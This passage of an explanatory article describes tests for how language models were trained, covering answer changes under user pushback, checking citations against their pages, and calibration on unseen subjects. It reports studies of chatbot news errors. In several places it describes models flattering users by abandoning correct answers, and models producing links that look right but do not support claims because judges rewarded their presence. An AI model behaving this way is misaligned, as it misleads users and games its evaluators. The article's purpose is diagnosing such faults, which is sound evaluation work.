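If the model changes its answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?", it probably learned to do so in post-training, because Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers. If it changes its answer only when the user suggests another one, it may just have been unsure. Running the test separately on questions the model answers reliably helps show whether uncertainty is the cause. A model that also rejects valid corrections may have been trained on too many conversations with users who were always wrong.

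The test should also record confidence before and after the objection. If a model keeps "Freiburg" but lowers its confidence from 95% to 50% after a bare "Are you sure?", it has avoided a wrong answer but still treated the objection as strong evidence.

### Checking citations against their pages

A checker has to open the cited pages to test the citations. A dead link suggests the model wrote the address from memory, perhaps because its training examples contained links without the pages behind them. If the page is about the right subject but doesn't support the claim, the raters or judge probably rewarded the presence of a link. If the page supports the claim but is unreliable, the reward may not have depended on reliability. The checker also needs a record of the pages the model found but didn't cite, to detect cherry-picking.

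News organisations have done this kind of checking by hand. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU concluded that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news, whatever the language or country.

A newer test by the start-up Forum AI, described in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure counts bias and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors. The chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of replies about foreign policy. Forum AI also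 reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If that is right, readers who judge an answer by how its citations look would do worse than readers who ignore them. But the newspaper gives no figures for this finding, and Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model.

In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the judge models see the finished document but not the sources it cites. The company instructs them to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". Training a model on these judgements would reward citations that look right, whether or not the sources support them. In Harvey LAB-AA, the company's version of a legal test, the judges by contrast compare the work with the source documents, and a single material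 hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

Before relying on an automated checker, a developer can test it by swapping the links in a well-sourced answer so that each leads to the wrong page. A checker that reads the pages should reject nearly all of the swapped links. Such swaps barely changed the judgments of the judges that Hou and colleagues tested, which couldn't open pages.

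### A subject absent from training

The last test uses a subject that the developer kept out of every fine-tuning stage. Calibration on familiar subjects is a poor guide to calibration on new ones, since even models trained with RLCR were much less well calibrated outside their training subject.

A worse ECE can have two causes that need different remedies. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to half its answers on the new subject and 40% to the other half, but gets only 30% right overall. It might be right on 50% of the 80%-confidence answers and 10% of the 40%-confidence answers, or it might be right on 30% of the answers at both confidence levels.

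| Right at 80% confidence | Right at 40% confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the model still separates stronger answers from weaker ones, and the developer can correct its numbers by subtracting 30 points from each. A modest set of checked questions is enough to find that correction. In the second case, the numbers don't separate stronger answers from weaker ones in the new subject. The model has probably learned cues that work only in its training subjects, and needs training on more varied subjects.

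Outsiders can't easily run this test on a commercial model, because they don't know what it was trained on. Private questions partly solve this. Artificial Analysis reports that, across 86 models, Net Scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that the models had memorised the public ones. But this doesn't show that the models' calibration transfers to a new subject.

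Comparisons between subjects can also mislead. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models got 57% of specialist questions wrong and 34% of general ones. But more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to invite mistakes, so the gap may have little to do with specialist knowledge.

### Why scores can't identify the training method

When a released model gives a wrong answer without hedging, the example answers it was fine-tuned on may have asserted facts it didn't know, its reward model may have scored hedged answers lower, or its reinforcement learning may have rewarded only right answers. Any of these would produce the same reply. Sadi and colleagues note that their results match what Kalai and colleagues would expect from accuracy-only evaluation, but they claim only to describe how the models behave.

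Comparing products doesn't remove this ambiguity, because Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning and standing instructions, and probably in size. Carbon's lower hallucination rate could come from a reward for abstaining, from better knowledge of its own limits, or from an instruction to answer only when sure. The change since November 2025 in which developers lead could also reflect new training methods or simply new models.

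Chatbots with search are even harder to interpret. If one answers a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a different search result, a changed instruction or random sampling is a more likely cause than retraining.

Combining several tests can still narrow down the possibilities. If a model states a well-calibrated confidence when asked but doesn't hedge its ordinary prose, its training taught it to estimate its uncertainty but not to express it unprompted. Either SFT or preference training could have caused that. To find out which, the developer has to compare checkpoints or train two copies that differ in only one stage.
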